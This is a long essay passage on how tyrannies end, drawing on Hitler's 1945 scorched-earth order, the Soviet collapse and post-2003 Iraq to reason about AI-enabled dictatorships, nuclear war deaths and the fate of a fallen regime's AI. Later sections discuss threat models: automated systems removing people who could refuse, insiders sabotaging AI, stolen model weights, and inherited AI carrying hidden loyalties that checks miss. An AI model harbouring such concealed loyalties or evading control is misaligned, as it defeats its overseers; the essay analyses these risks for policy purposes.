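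Army officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb on 20 July 1944 but only wounded him. The regime then executed the plotters, gave Himmler command of the army's reserves at home, and relied more heavily on the party's regional chiefs. German military courts put to death well over 10,000 soldiers during the war, whereas the United States executed one man for desertion.

Germans also fought on for reasons other than terror. Many soldiers feared the Red Army's revenge for German crimes, and commanders in the east wanted time for troops and refugees to escape westwards. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which left the leaders nothing to bargain for, and men who had organised mass murder expected to hang. Most of these motives would also be present at the end of an AI-enabled tyranny, and its ruler might have fewer generals to fear.

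### The order to destroy Germany

On 18 March 1945 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler in a memorandum that the economy could last another four to eight weeks at most. He urged Hitler to use what remained to help the population survive. According to a letter Speer wrote eleven days later, Hitler answered that if the war was lost the nation was lost too. Hitler said that the good Germans had already died and the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation", so there was no need to preserve what the survivors would require for even a primitive existence.

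The next day Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use "either now or later". Army commands were to destroy railways, bridges and telephone lines. The Gauleiters, the party's regional chiefs, were to destroy factories and supply works. Any order to the contrary was void. The stated reason was military, but GHDI's *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, which prints the order and Speer's letter, interprets the order as Hitler's attempt to punish the Germans for losing.

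Speer begged Hitler to reconsider, and by the end of March had persuaded him to give Speer sole authority over how to carry out the order. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* recounts that Hitler realised Speer would almost certainly obstruct it, but gave way. Speer's ministry, the army and the civil administration then blocked much of the destruction, although retreating troops still blew up many bridges. Kershaw regards this as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was failing.

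Speer had run an arms industry on slave labour, and the Nuremberg court sentenced him to twenty years in prison for it. Much of the story depends on his own letter and on his testimony when he was on trial for his life. He also did not act alone. Factory owners wanted to keep their factories, and mayors knew that their towns would need water the week after the Americans arrived. Such self-interest is less admirable than conscience but probably more common, and the order could not go far without the people who had it.

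WW2 Days' *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler's "Nero Order"* mentions comparable earlier orders to the commander of Paris, Dietrich von Choltitz, two days before Allied troops entered the city, and to the governor of the occupied Netherlands in late 1944. Choltitz surrendered Paris with its bridges standing and later took the credit, though he also had too few men to destroy much of the city.

### When nobody can refuse

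A dictator would like to be free of people such as Speer and Choltitz. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe two ways AI might help. A ruler can use it to watch subordinates more closely, or to do their work so that he no longer needs them. Gunitsky (2026) summarises the article in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*

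China's Zero Trust system monitored officials by comparing records from more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. There are also early moves toward replacing people with AI. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors do not exist and therefore cannot be arrested, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years.

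Better surveillance would not have gotten Hitler's order carried out. He already suspected that Speer would sabotage it, but with Germany collapsing he had no replacement who could make the army and the ministries obey. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues more generally that a regime can see disobedience without being able to stop it, because its henchmen can still shirk or defect. Surveillance would matter more in the years before a regime's collapse. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects it to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse. A regime that had used it for decades might have no officials like Speer left by the time it gave its last order.

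Replacing the subordinates with a single system would be worse. If 500 local officials were each in charge of destroying one power station, and each independently had a 20% chance of refusing, about 100 stations would survive, and almost certainly between 75 and 125. If a single system controlled all 500 demolition charges, and the one engineer who could stop it had the same 20% chance of refusing, an average of 100 stations would still survive, but there would be an 80% chance that none did. A country can rebuild far more easily from a fifth of its power supply than from nothing, so the single system is much more dangerous even though the average is the same. Real refusals are not independent. In 1945 Speer encouraged others to hold back, and everyone could hear the guns, which made refusing safer.

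Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that a ruler could do without people altogether. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work himself. They call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes sold the throne. Russia already favors its computer specialists with deferments from conscription, tax breaks for their firms and cheap mortgages.

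This is a safeguard, but a weaker one than Germany had. The engineers would be few, well paid and easy to keep in one place. They might never learn of the order they would have wanted to refuse, because the ruler could have built it into the system years earlier. Speer had ten days to change Hitler's mind, whereas an automated demolition might take minutes. Gunitsky reports that one prominent AI researcher told him such systems would soon run without human help.

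David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to be able to launch its nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. The designers considered making it fully automatic but decided to leave the final step to a few duty officers in a bunker, who could have refused to take it.

### A quicker end

AI could also make the end of a regime much less bloody than Germany's. The officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 had one bomb, and then had to seize Berlin by telephoning orders to men who soon heard that he was alive. If they had killed him and made peace, most of the 2.6 million German soldiers who died afterwards might have lived. An attacker with good enough AI might locate a ruler precisely and cut him off from his forces without destroying the country's power stations. The more the state depended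 on a central system, the less fighting there would be after someone captured it.

Insiders might also sabotage the system. Gunitsky and Schneier point out that engineers who had made a deal with a rival could delay warnings by a few hours or degrade the camera feeds at the right moment. Many regimes would also be renting their AI from abroad. The Emirates' plans depend on a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle, both subject to American law, are to operate. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A similar shutdown would badly disrupt a dictatorship that relied on a foreign company's agents to run much of its government.

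None of this helps against a regime that makes its own AI and rules the whole world. A narrow strike is also dangerous because a ruler who fears dying in the first minute of a war has a strong motive to let machines retaliate without him, as Perimeter was nearly built to do. Killing him would then set off the catastrophe that the strike was supposed to avoid. Germany's armies surrendered eight days after Hitler shot himself, because soldiers who had sworn an oath to him no longer saw a reason to keep it. A ruler's death alone would not stop weapons programmed to carry out his instructions.

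### What came back

Japan's bombed cities recovered well. American aircraft attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Donald Davis and David Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) compared how far each city fell behind the others between 1940 and 1947 with how fast it grew from then until 1960. A city that the war had left 10% smaller, relative to the rest, had typically made up about the whole 10% by 1960. Nagasaki was back on its old growth path by about that year and Hiroshima by about 1975.

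Vietnam is the harder test, because American aircraft dropped about twice the weight of bombs on Indochina that British and American aircraft together dropped in the Second World War. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, used American military records for 584 districts. Because planes may have concentrated on places that already differed from the rest, they also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the line negotiators drew between North and South in 1954. Districts near the line got many more bombs simply because of where they were. By 2002 the heavily bombed districts were no poorer than the others and did no worse in consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density.

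As with the Cambodian communes, these comparisons would not show any harm that held back the whole country. Part of the recovery also came from places that had escaped the bombs, because a burnt-out city draws builders, money and migrants from the rest of the country. Hiroshima regained its population largely through migrants and new children rather than the people who had lived there in 1945.

Who governs the rebuilding also matters. Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm repeated the Japanese analysis for Germany in 2004 and found that bombed cities in the west had returned to their earlier growth paths, while those in communist East Germany had not. Universities rebuilt their buildings faster than they replaced their scholars, and anti-Semitic beliefs persisted through the lifetimes of people who had learned them as children.

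Some things ended up better than they had been before Hitler. The Allies occupied Germany in four zones, tried some of its leaders and, in the western zones, introduced a new currency in June 1948. American aid under the Marshall Plan followed, and by the mid-1950s West Germany's output per person had passed its pre-war level. The West German constitution of May 1949 responded directly to the failure of democracy in 1933. It removed the sweeping emergency powers that presidents had used to bypass parliament, and it lets parliament dismiss a chancellor only by electing another. It also puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment. People who had just lived under a tyranny were trying to lock in those principles, and they relied on a new constitutional court to enforce them.

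The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. France and Germany, which had fought three wars since 1870, agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel under a common authority with four other countries, and they have not fought since. These changes were an improvement on 1932, but nobody can say whether they were an improvement on what would have happened without Hitler, because Germany might still have reached a lasting peace with France, with less loss of life.

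Other damage lasted for decades or was never repaired. Eastern Germany went from one dictatorship to another, which lasted forty years. Some 12 million Germans fled or were driven out of eastern Europe, and their towns became Polish, Czech or Russian. There were about 16.6 million Jews in the world in 1939, and there are still slightly fewer today. About 3 million of them lived in Poland, where the Yiddish-speaking towns no longer exist.

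West Germany's recovery also needed an outside country with food, money and working institutions to spare. The United States had come through the war with its cities intact. After a nuclear war there might be no such country.

### A similar war today

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it used two before the war ended. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, gives a worldwide total of about 12,500 nuclear warheads, nearly nine tenths of them American or Russian. Direct deaths from using a large share of them are fairly easy to estimate, because blast and burns depend mainly on where the bombs fall. Indirect deaths could be many times more numerous and are far harder to estimate.

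Most of the indirect deaths would come from hunger. Burning cities would send up soot, and if the fires were hot enough, the soot would reach the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and stay there for years. It would start to dim the sunlight and cool the surface within weeks, and the effects would peak after two or three years. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) modelled how six nuclear wars would affect climate, crops, livestock and fisheries. CBS News reported the results for the smallest and the largest. A war with about 100 weapons and 5 million tonnes of soot would kill 27 million people directly and about 255 million through famine. A war with 4,400 weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot, such as one between Russia and the United States with its allies, would kill 360 million directly and more than 5 billion through famine. Xia and colleagues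 also estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

Other effects look small by comparison. A nuclear war would damage the ozone layer, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the change in ultraviolet radiation would cause more than 75,000 additional deaths in some cases.

The famine figures have held up better as warnings than as predictions, for reasons involving both the fires and the food. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled the fires and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than those figures assume. The researcher Florian Jehn, in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), notes that their data and code are not easily available, so others cannot reproduce the result. He also notes that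 the studies on the other side come from a small group of people and mostly reuse the same few climate simulations. Estimates of how well a modern city would burn vary so widely that the lowest make nuclear winter impossible and the highest make it certain.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian government scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in keeping a first strike credible has shaped their judgement. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that their fire models are wrong.

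The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) does not choose between the camps and includes no modelling of its own, but it offers more realistic wars to model. The largest has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the war that Xia and colleagues estimated would starve 5 billion people. According to the report, a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. It was still at work as of November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

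The other dispute is about what the survivors would do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only a little. Jehn cites work by Rivers and colleagues in which trade continues and countries quickly switch to other foods, such as seaweed, crops moved to warmer regions and protein grown in tanks. Most of the famine deaths, and perhaps all, could then be prevented. Neither set of assumptions seems likely. Countries banned rice exports in 2007 and 2008 over a far smaller shortage, and NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any explosion. But billions of hungry people would not go two years without trying to find other food. The evidence suggests that a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions and could kill billions,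 depending largely on trade and politics.

Such a war could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. Even the worst estimate leaves about 3 billion people alive, and according to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, a 2025 study of how the United States might feed itself without crops, treats a total loss of crops as an unlikely result of nuclear winter. The more serious danger is that survivors never rebuild anything as good. They would be hungry and armed, and whoever controlled the remaining food could easily become the next tyrant. The war that ended the tyranny would then also have destroyed a large part of the future's value.

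Biological weapons make total loss easier to imagine. Unlike a warhead, a contagious germ multiplies and can spread to neutral countries. Releasing one would take very few people, so a defeated ruler could find it easier than Hitler found the demolition of Germany. A regime that had secretly vaccinated its supporters might not regard it as suicide. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* identified famine after a nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons, as two threats with a "non-zero" chance of causing human extinction this century. The commission relied on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which forecasters with good records gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. The odds would presumably be higher during a war that a cornered regime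 was losing.

The German army shrank as men died, deserted or gave themselves up, and by April 1945 whole units were surrendering. A force of autonomous drones would keep fighting as long as it had power and spare parts, so a regime could fight on much longer after everyone knew it had lost.

### War or waiting

Nazi Germany is a poor guide to whether anyone should start a war to remove a tyrant, because Germany attacked its victims and left them no choice. Leaving it in power would also almost certainly have led to more deaths than fighting it, given how fast it was murdering people and its plans to starve or expel tens of millions more in the east. Cambodia is a clearer case of a short war that saved lives. The Khmer Rouge were responsible for roughly half a million deaths a year when Vietnam invaded, for reasons of its own, and drove them from the capital in about two weeks.

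The Soviet Union, unlike Nazi Germany, came to an end without a world war, in 1991. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten it with war, while only America had the bomb, to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Waiting turned out to be the better choice, although it included the Cuban missile crisis and might have ended differently. Stalin's rule was terrible enough to make Russell's argument tempting, but the Soviet state killed far fewer people after Stalin's death.

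If only deaths mattered, the choice between war and waiting would be fairly simple. A regime that kills 200,000 people a year and has a 2% chance of falling in any one year will last another 50 years on average and kill about 10 million. A war that kills 30 million to remove it would kill three times as many people as waiting. If the regime kills a million a year, waiting would lead to about 50 million deaths, and the war would save lives. This leaves out the misery of people living under the regime, which counts in favour of war, and the chance that the war fails to remove it, which counts against.

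AI changes the calculation about going to war, because waiting for a regime to fall might mean waiting forever. 80,000 Hours guesses that a ruler who had the technology to make a regime permanent, and tried to, would succeed about 5% of the time. If a war against such a ruler had a 60% chance of removing him, it would lower the risk of permanent tyranny by 3 percentage points. If the war also had more than a 3% chance of leaving civilisation beyond recovery, and the two outcomes were equally bad, fighting would make the long-run future worse. The risk may well be below 3% against a regime with no nuclear or biological weapons, but nobody could be confident of that against a nuclear power. A permanent tyranny might also be worse than a ruined civilisation, which would justify taking a greater risk.

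The regime's position may strengthen every year, as its machines replace more of the people who could disobey. This is the best argument for acting early, but frightened governments also use it to justify attacking rivals, and intelligence about a closed state is usually poor. A government that went to war to prevent an outcome it guessed was 5% likely would kill millions of people, most of them the regime's own subjects, who would have no say in the decision.

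Outsiders have options between invading and waiting that could make refusal more likely. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, points out that AI tools also help citizens to organise and make it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. Foreign governments could shelter engineers who defect, and they could announce in advance that anyone who disobeys an order to launch or demolish will get credit for it in court. The drawback is that some of the people best placed to refuse, and so to earn leniency, will have done dreadful things. The offer would also have to be believable. Speer, who obstructed the order of March 1945, served all twenty years of his sentence, and an engineer in his position would want to know beforehand how much refusing would reduce the punishment.

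## The Soviet Union in 1991 and Iraq in 2003: the collapse of a state

The Soviet Union ended without a world war, but millions of its former citizens died early in the years that followed. Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq fell in April 2003, three weeks into an American-led invasion, and far more Iraqis died after its fall than during the invasion. In both countries, most of the deaths came while new rulers were deciding what to do with the state.

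### Deaths after the Soviet collapse

Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, mostly among men of working age. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that the rate of premature death among Russian men rose by 68%, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. The rate in Latvia rose almost as much. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths across the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia.

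Any such total depends on which earlier death rate counts as normal, and death rates in the late 1980s were unusually low. Gorbachev began an anti-alcohol campaign in 1985, and deaths among men fell abruptly. The campaign lapsed a few years later. *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* attributes a large share of the later surge in deaths to the campaign's end and concludes that the move to capitalism and democracy was less lethal than people commonly suggest. Some of the heavy drinkers the campaign had kept alive would have died a few years later whatever happened to the Soviet Union.

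*The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly changes in men's life expectancy with yearly changes in deaths from alcohol poisoning, and found a correlation of −0.95 for 1984 to 2003. Alcohol poisoning causes fewer than 2% of Russian deaths, so it can't have lowered life expectancy much by itself. But deaths from it are a rough measure of how many people drink dangerously, and dangerous drinking also kills through heart disease, accidents and violence.

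The rival explanation is economic shock. Azarova and colleagues studied 20 Russian towns that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, the state sold at least 90% of the main firm within two years. The other ten had been similar in 1991, but the state sold their main firms more slowly. Researchers interviewed residents about their parents, siblings and partners to gather records of about 12,000 men. Between 1992 and 1998, working-age men in the towns that privatised quickly were 13% more likely to die than similar men in the other towns, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 26%. These firms had often provided housing, clinics and childcare as well as wages.

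A 13% gap is small beside a 68% rise, so the speed of privatisation explains only part of the crisis. The economic shock as a whole may explain more, because towns that privatised slowly also went through the collapse. The economic explanation overlaps with the one based on alcohol. Danilova and colleagues think people drank more partly because the state had given up control of alcohol and cheap spirits had become widely available, and partly because they had lost their jobs and savings.

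The successor governments' actions also seem to have mattered. Life expectancy in the Baltic states recovered quickly in the late 1990s, according to *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016*, while Russia went through another economic crisis in 1998. Russian men regained their 1990 life expectancy only around 2011, so the higher death rate lasted about twenty years.

### Who took over the state

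Russia's recorded output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998. Part of the fall was less painful than it sounds, because Soviet statistics had counted tanks and unwanted goods, and the new figures missed much private trade. But wages went unpaid for months, and inflation destroyed people's savings.

Meanwhile the state was privatising almost everything it owned. From 1992 it gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, and managers often gained control of the firms they ran. In 1995 the government, short of cash before an election, borrowed from a few bankers and put up shares in its best companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the bankers kept the shares after auctions they had largely organised themselves. One of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, when a common estimate of its value was $5 billion.

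The security services survived. Yeltsin, the Russian president, split the KGB into several agencies in 1991. One became the foreign intelligence service, and most of the domestic side became the FSB after two changes of name. The new agencies kept many of the same officers and most of the files. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, ran the FSB from 1998 to 1999 and became president at the end of 1999. In Belarus the service kept the name KGB.

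### The warheads outside Russia

The Soviet Union left about 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), a collection of declassified documents, 3,429 of the long-range warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The table's weapons figures come from *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022). The treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the three countries promised not to have nuclear weapons.

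| Country | Long-range weapons inherited | Parliament voted to join the treaty | Last weapon left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,240 missile warheads, about 600 cruise missiles | November 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,040 missile warheads, 370 cruise missiles | December 1993 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 missile warheads | February 1993 | November 1996 |

Ukraine had about 2,600 shorter-range weapons too, and Belarus more than 100. These were easier to steal, and Russia had removed all of them by the summer of 1992. The Soviet army had begun quietly withdrawing such weapons from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics and the Caucasus in the late 1980s.

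The new countries had the long-range weapons but did not control them. Underground cables ran from the missile bases to Moscow, where Yeltsin and the commander of the former Soviet forces held the authority to launch. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014) describes the 43rd Rocket Army, whose 35,000 men in Ukraine and Belarus guarded more long-range warheads than Britain, France and China had combined. Its soldiers gradually swore loyalty to Ukraine, but the top commanders there remained under their Soviet oath until early 1994, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

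The United States paid for much of the work. In 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million a year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and NTI reports that such aid had reached about $4 billion by 2001. The United States also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use in power stations, for about $17 billion over twenty years. Ukraine held out for a share of the proceeds. Under a deal in January 1994, Russia took Ukraine's warheads and sent back fuel for Ukrainian reactors, and the United States covered the cost.

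The transfer of weapons to Russia nearly failed several times. In February 1992 Ukraine stopped sending them because it had no proof that Russia was destroying them, and it resumed only in April, after the two presidents agreed on checks. A summit in September 1993 broke down when the Ukrainians noticed that the Russian draft covered "all" warheads, including those on 46 missiles that Ukraine wanted to leave out. In 1995 the new president of Belarus, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, halted the removal of the last 18 missiles because he expected his country to unite with Russia, and the removal resumed only after a visit from the Russian defence minister. Russia's own laboratories were also in trouble, and in July 1993 its atomic energy minister warned Yeltsin that two weapons centres had not paid salaries that month.

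Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, calculated in December 1991 that the Soviets could lose 250 nuclear weapons even if they kept control of 99%. According to the National Security Archive, they lost none. This was partly because the states that inherited the weapons did not much want them. The Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians and Belarusians against anything nuclear, and Ukraine's leaders saw that weapons run from Moscow would tie them to Moscow. Russia also had several ways to make the weapons useless. In early 1992 Yeltsin told the Americans that his government was considering disabling the missiles abroad by changing a small part during routine maintenance. By May 1993, according to a National Security Archive chronology, Russia had removed the flight codes from cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases. The warheads were also ageing, and a Russian official said in 1994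 that they had a permitted life of 12 years and predicted that Ukraine would soon ask Russia to take them away.

Ukraine also received written assurances in Budapest in December 1994 that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014. A future government that inherited a fallen regime's weapons might remember this and ask for stronger guarantees before giving them up.

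### Iraq's two orders

American forces took Baghdad on 9 April 2003. Before the war, President Bush had approved a plan to keep most of the regular Iraqi army and use it for reconstruction. Paul Bremer, whom he sent to run the country, arrived on 12 May and soon disbanded the army instead. His first order, on 16 May, dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed any full member of the party from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and state firms. Estimates of the number dismissed run from about 20,000 to 100,000. George Tenet, who was then head of the CIA, later wrote that some 40,000 of them were teachers who had joined the party only to keep their jobs.

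A second order, on 23 May, dissolved the army, the Republican Guard and several security services. The armed forces alone had about 385,000 members. Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, and in June American troops shot two of them dead. Days later Bremer offered most of the former soldiers monthly payments, but many officers had already lost their rank, income and standing. They still knew how to fight, and the country was full of unguarded weapons. Iraqi officials reported in 2004 that about 340 tonnes of high explosive had gone missing from one site, al-Qaqaa, after the invasion.

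Some former officers joined the insurgency. A former colonel in Saddam's air defences, known as Haji Bakr, planned much of the Islamic State's takeover of northern Syria. By one Iraqi analyst's count in 2014, about a third of the group leader's 25 deputies had been officers under Saddam. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad had warned Bremer that his first order would drive tens of thousands of Baathists underground. In 2016, Britain's official inquiry into the war concluded that limiting the purge to the Baath Party's top three ranks could have done far less damage to Iraq's recovery and stability.

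Bremer argues that no army remained to disband. The soldiers had gone home during the invasion and looters had stripped the barracks. Most conscripts were Shia, and he doubted that they would return to serve under mainly Sunni officers. He also says Kurdish leaders threatened to leave Iraq if he recalled the army. American officers who had been working with the old army disagreed, and pointed out that more than 100,000 soldiers had already registered to come back. Bremer accepts that he should not have handed the purge over to Iraqi politicians, who applied it more widely than he intended. In 2010 the commission that inherited the purge barred more than 500 candidates from a parliamentary election.

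Iraq would probably have been violent even without the two orders. The Americans had too few troops to stop the looting, jihadists such as Abu Musab al-Zarqawi were trying to start a sectarian war, and the worst killing followed the bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006. Shia militias did much of that killing, and Saddam's officers did not lead them. The orders are much more likely to have strengthened the Sunni insurgency than to have caused the whole war.

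No one knows exactly how many people died. From the invasion to mid-2006, the Iraq Body Count project recorded about 48,000 civilian deaths from violence, mostly from press reports. For the same period, a household survey by Iraq's health ministry and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths, and another, which *The Lancet* published in 2006, estimated about 600,000. A later survey put all excess deaths up to 2011 at about 405,000, with a margin of error from 48,000 to 751,000. The two orders' share of these deaths can't be measured, because no one can observe what would have happened without them. If, for illustration, they were responsible for a tenth of the violent deaths before mid-2006, they caused about 15,000 deaths by the health ministry's estimate and 60,000 by *The Lancet*'s.

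### How autocracies usually end

Geddes and colleagues compiled data on autocratic regimes that can show how typical these two endings were. Coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions count as endings by force, while elections and rule changes made by insiders do not. Fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of the others. Since a little under half of the regimes that broke down gave way to democracy, force must have ended roughly half of them.

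What follows a regime's fall also depends on its type. In a personalist regime, one man controls policy and appointments, as Saddam did. Force ended more than 80% of these regimes, and they were less likely than military or one-party regimes to give way to democracy. One-party regimes such as the Soviet Union's had better outcomes, although force ended more than 60% of them. Military regimes had the best outcomes, since officers more often negotiated their exit and returned to barracks. Monarchies may have the worst outcomes, but the data include only eight that fell. Democracy replaced only one of them, and long civil wars followed in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

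The odds that a fallen regime gives way to democracy have improved since the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, democracy replaced about two thirds of the one-party regimes that broke down and about half of the personalist ones. In the formerly communist countries, including the new states, the figure was 61%. These are averages, and Geddes and colleagues stress that they have not separated the effect of violence from other causes. A country that needs a war to remove its ruler may have had poor prospects anyway.

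Part of the explanation may be what rulers expect to happen to them. Of the personalist rulers who lost power, 69% were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of leaders of one-party regimes. Even where democracy followed, only 36% of personalist rulers avoided these outcomes. Such odds give a ruler good reason to fight to the end, so Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personalist ruler to leave would probably have to offer safe exile.

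An AI-enabled tyranny would probably resemble a personalist regime, but with even fewer officers and party officials who could negotiate on its behalf. If such tyrannies ended as personalist regimes usually do, their machines would often pass to another dictator.

### Who gets the machines

Whoever held the regime's data centres would possess its AI systems but might not control them, just as Ukraine in 1992 had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory that it did not control. The regime could have encrypted its models, or built its drones to obey only orders signed with a secret key. The keys might be with engineers who had fled, a foreign company or a faction still fighting in the provinces. If the AI ran the police and army by itself, as 80,000 Hours imagines it doing after a dictator's death, no successor could take control of it until they found a way to switch it off.

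The greatest difference from 1991 would be that a model can be copied. If the main model had 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, the file would be 2 terabytes. It would fit on a drive the size of a wallet, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in 27 minutes. Removing Ukraine's warheads took until June 1996, four and a half years after the Soviet Union ended. An inspector can also see when a stolen warhead is missing from its bunker, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

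Cheney's arithmetic would be far less reassuring for AI models, because one stolen copy can become a million, while losing one warhead out of 25,000 is a disaster of limited size. Suppose 1,000 people have access to a model file in the confused weeks after a regime falls, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a copy. The chance that at least one of them takes a copy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 people it is under 10%. The regime could therefore protect its models best by giving very few people access, which would also leave fewer people in a position to refuse its orders.

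Computers are easier to guard than AI models. A thief with one server could run a stolen model and ask it for help with a cyberattack, but using it to police a country would take thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity to run them. Like warheads, chips are easy to count and slow to move, so a successor or an outside power trying to secure the regime's AI might do better to guard the data centres first. This would not stop a foreign government with its own data centres from running a stolen model.

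Autonomous weapons would fall somewhere in between. Small drones are easy to hide and sell, as Iraq's explosives were, but their makers might be able to disable them remotely with a software update, much as Russia did to the cruise missiles in Ukraine. Anyone with access could use the same method, so an engineer loyal to the old ruler could disable the new government's drones just as easily.

The surveillance records might be the most dangerous thing to lose control of, since they would name the people who had opposed the regime and the people who had informed for it. In late 1989 and early 1990 the East German Stasi tore up sackfuls of files until protesters occupied its offices. Its foreign branch then got permission to destroy nearly all of its records, but a filmed index of its agents reached the CIA, which gave Germany copies only years later. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021,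 they gained access to equipment and databases that the Afghan government and its foreign allies had used to identify soldiers, police officers and officials, some by fingerprints and eye scans. The government had built these systems partly to stop commanders from claiming pay for soldiers who did not exist.

Even a well-meaning new government might keep using the old regime's AI systems. It would probably face armed supporters of that regime, and the surveillance system would already contain their names and locations. The same AI might be paying pensions and running the power grid, with no staff left who remembered how to do either by hand, so using it would feel like ordinary administration. Russia's leaders kept the KGB's officers for similar reasons, but those officers had memories and interests of their own. An AI system that obeyed its new owners would be easier to keep, provided they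 had checked it for hidden loyalties, which present methods often miss.

### Dismantling the old state or keeping it

The argument for keeping a fallen regime's state running is that people suffer when it stops. Schools, hospitals and pensions depend on officials, many of whom joined the ruling party because they had to. Armed men who lose their living may fight, as they did in Iraq. West Germany took a milder course in 1951, when a new law let most of the officials the Allies had dismissed return to public service. Many had been Nazis, and as a result some of the new courts and ministries were slow to prosecute Nazi crimes. West Germany still remained a democracy, though foreign troops were stationed there to safeguard it.

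An intact security service can outlast a change of government, which is the case for dismantling it. The KGB's successors did not restore communism, but Russia's ruler today came from their ranks, and the country has no real elections. East Germany instead abolished the Stasi and opened its files to the people it had spied on. It could do this because West Germany supplied judges, civil servants and money. A country without a rich neighbour would find this much harder.

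Automation weakens one argument against dismantling a fallen regime's apparatus and strengthens another. The strongest lesson of Iraq is that dismissed soldiers and officials may turn to violence. A surveillance system that has been switched off poses no such risk, so a new government could shut down the machines of repression and keep most of the people. But if a single model does all of a ministry's work, shutting it down stops every service at once. The government would have to separate the parts that pay pensions from those that track dissidents, and a regime that wanted to be hard to dismantle would have built them as one system.

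The engineers are the exception to the rule about people, because a dismissed engineer might take the AI model, whereas a dismissed teacher would leave only with a grievance. After 1991 the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia set up a centre in Moscow to pay Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar offer to the people who had built a dictator's AI would look like a reward for serving him. But the payments would be small compared with the damage those people could do by selling the model or their skills, and anyone who had ordered killings could still be tried.

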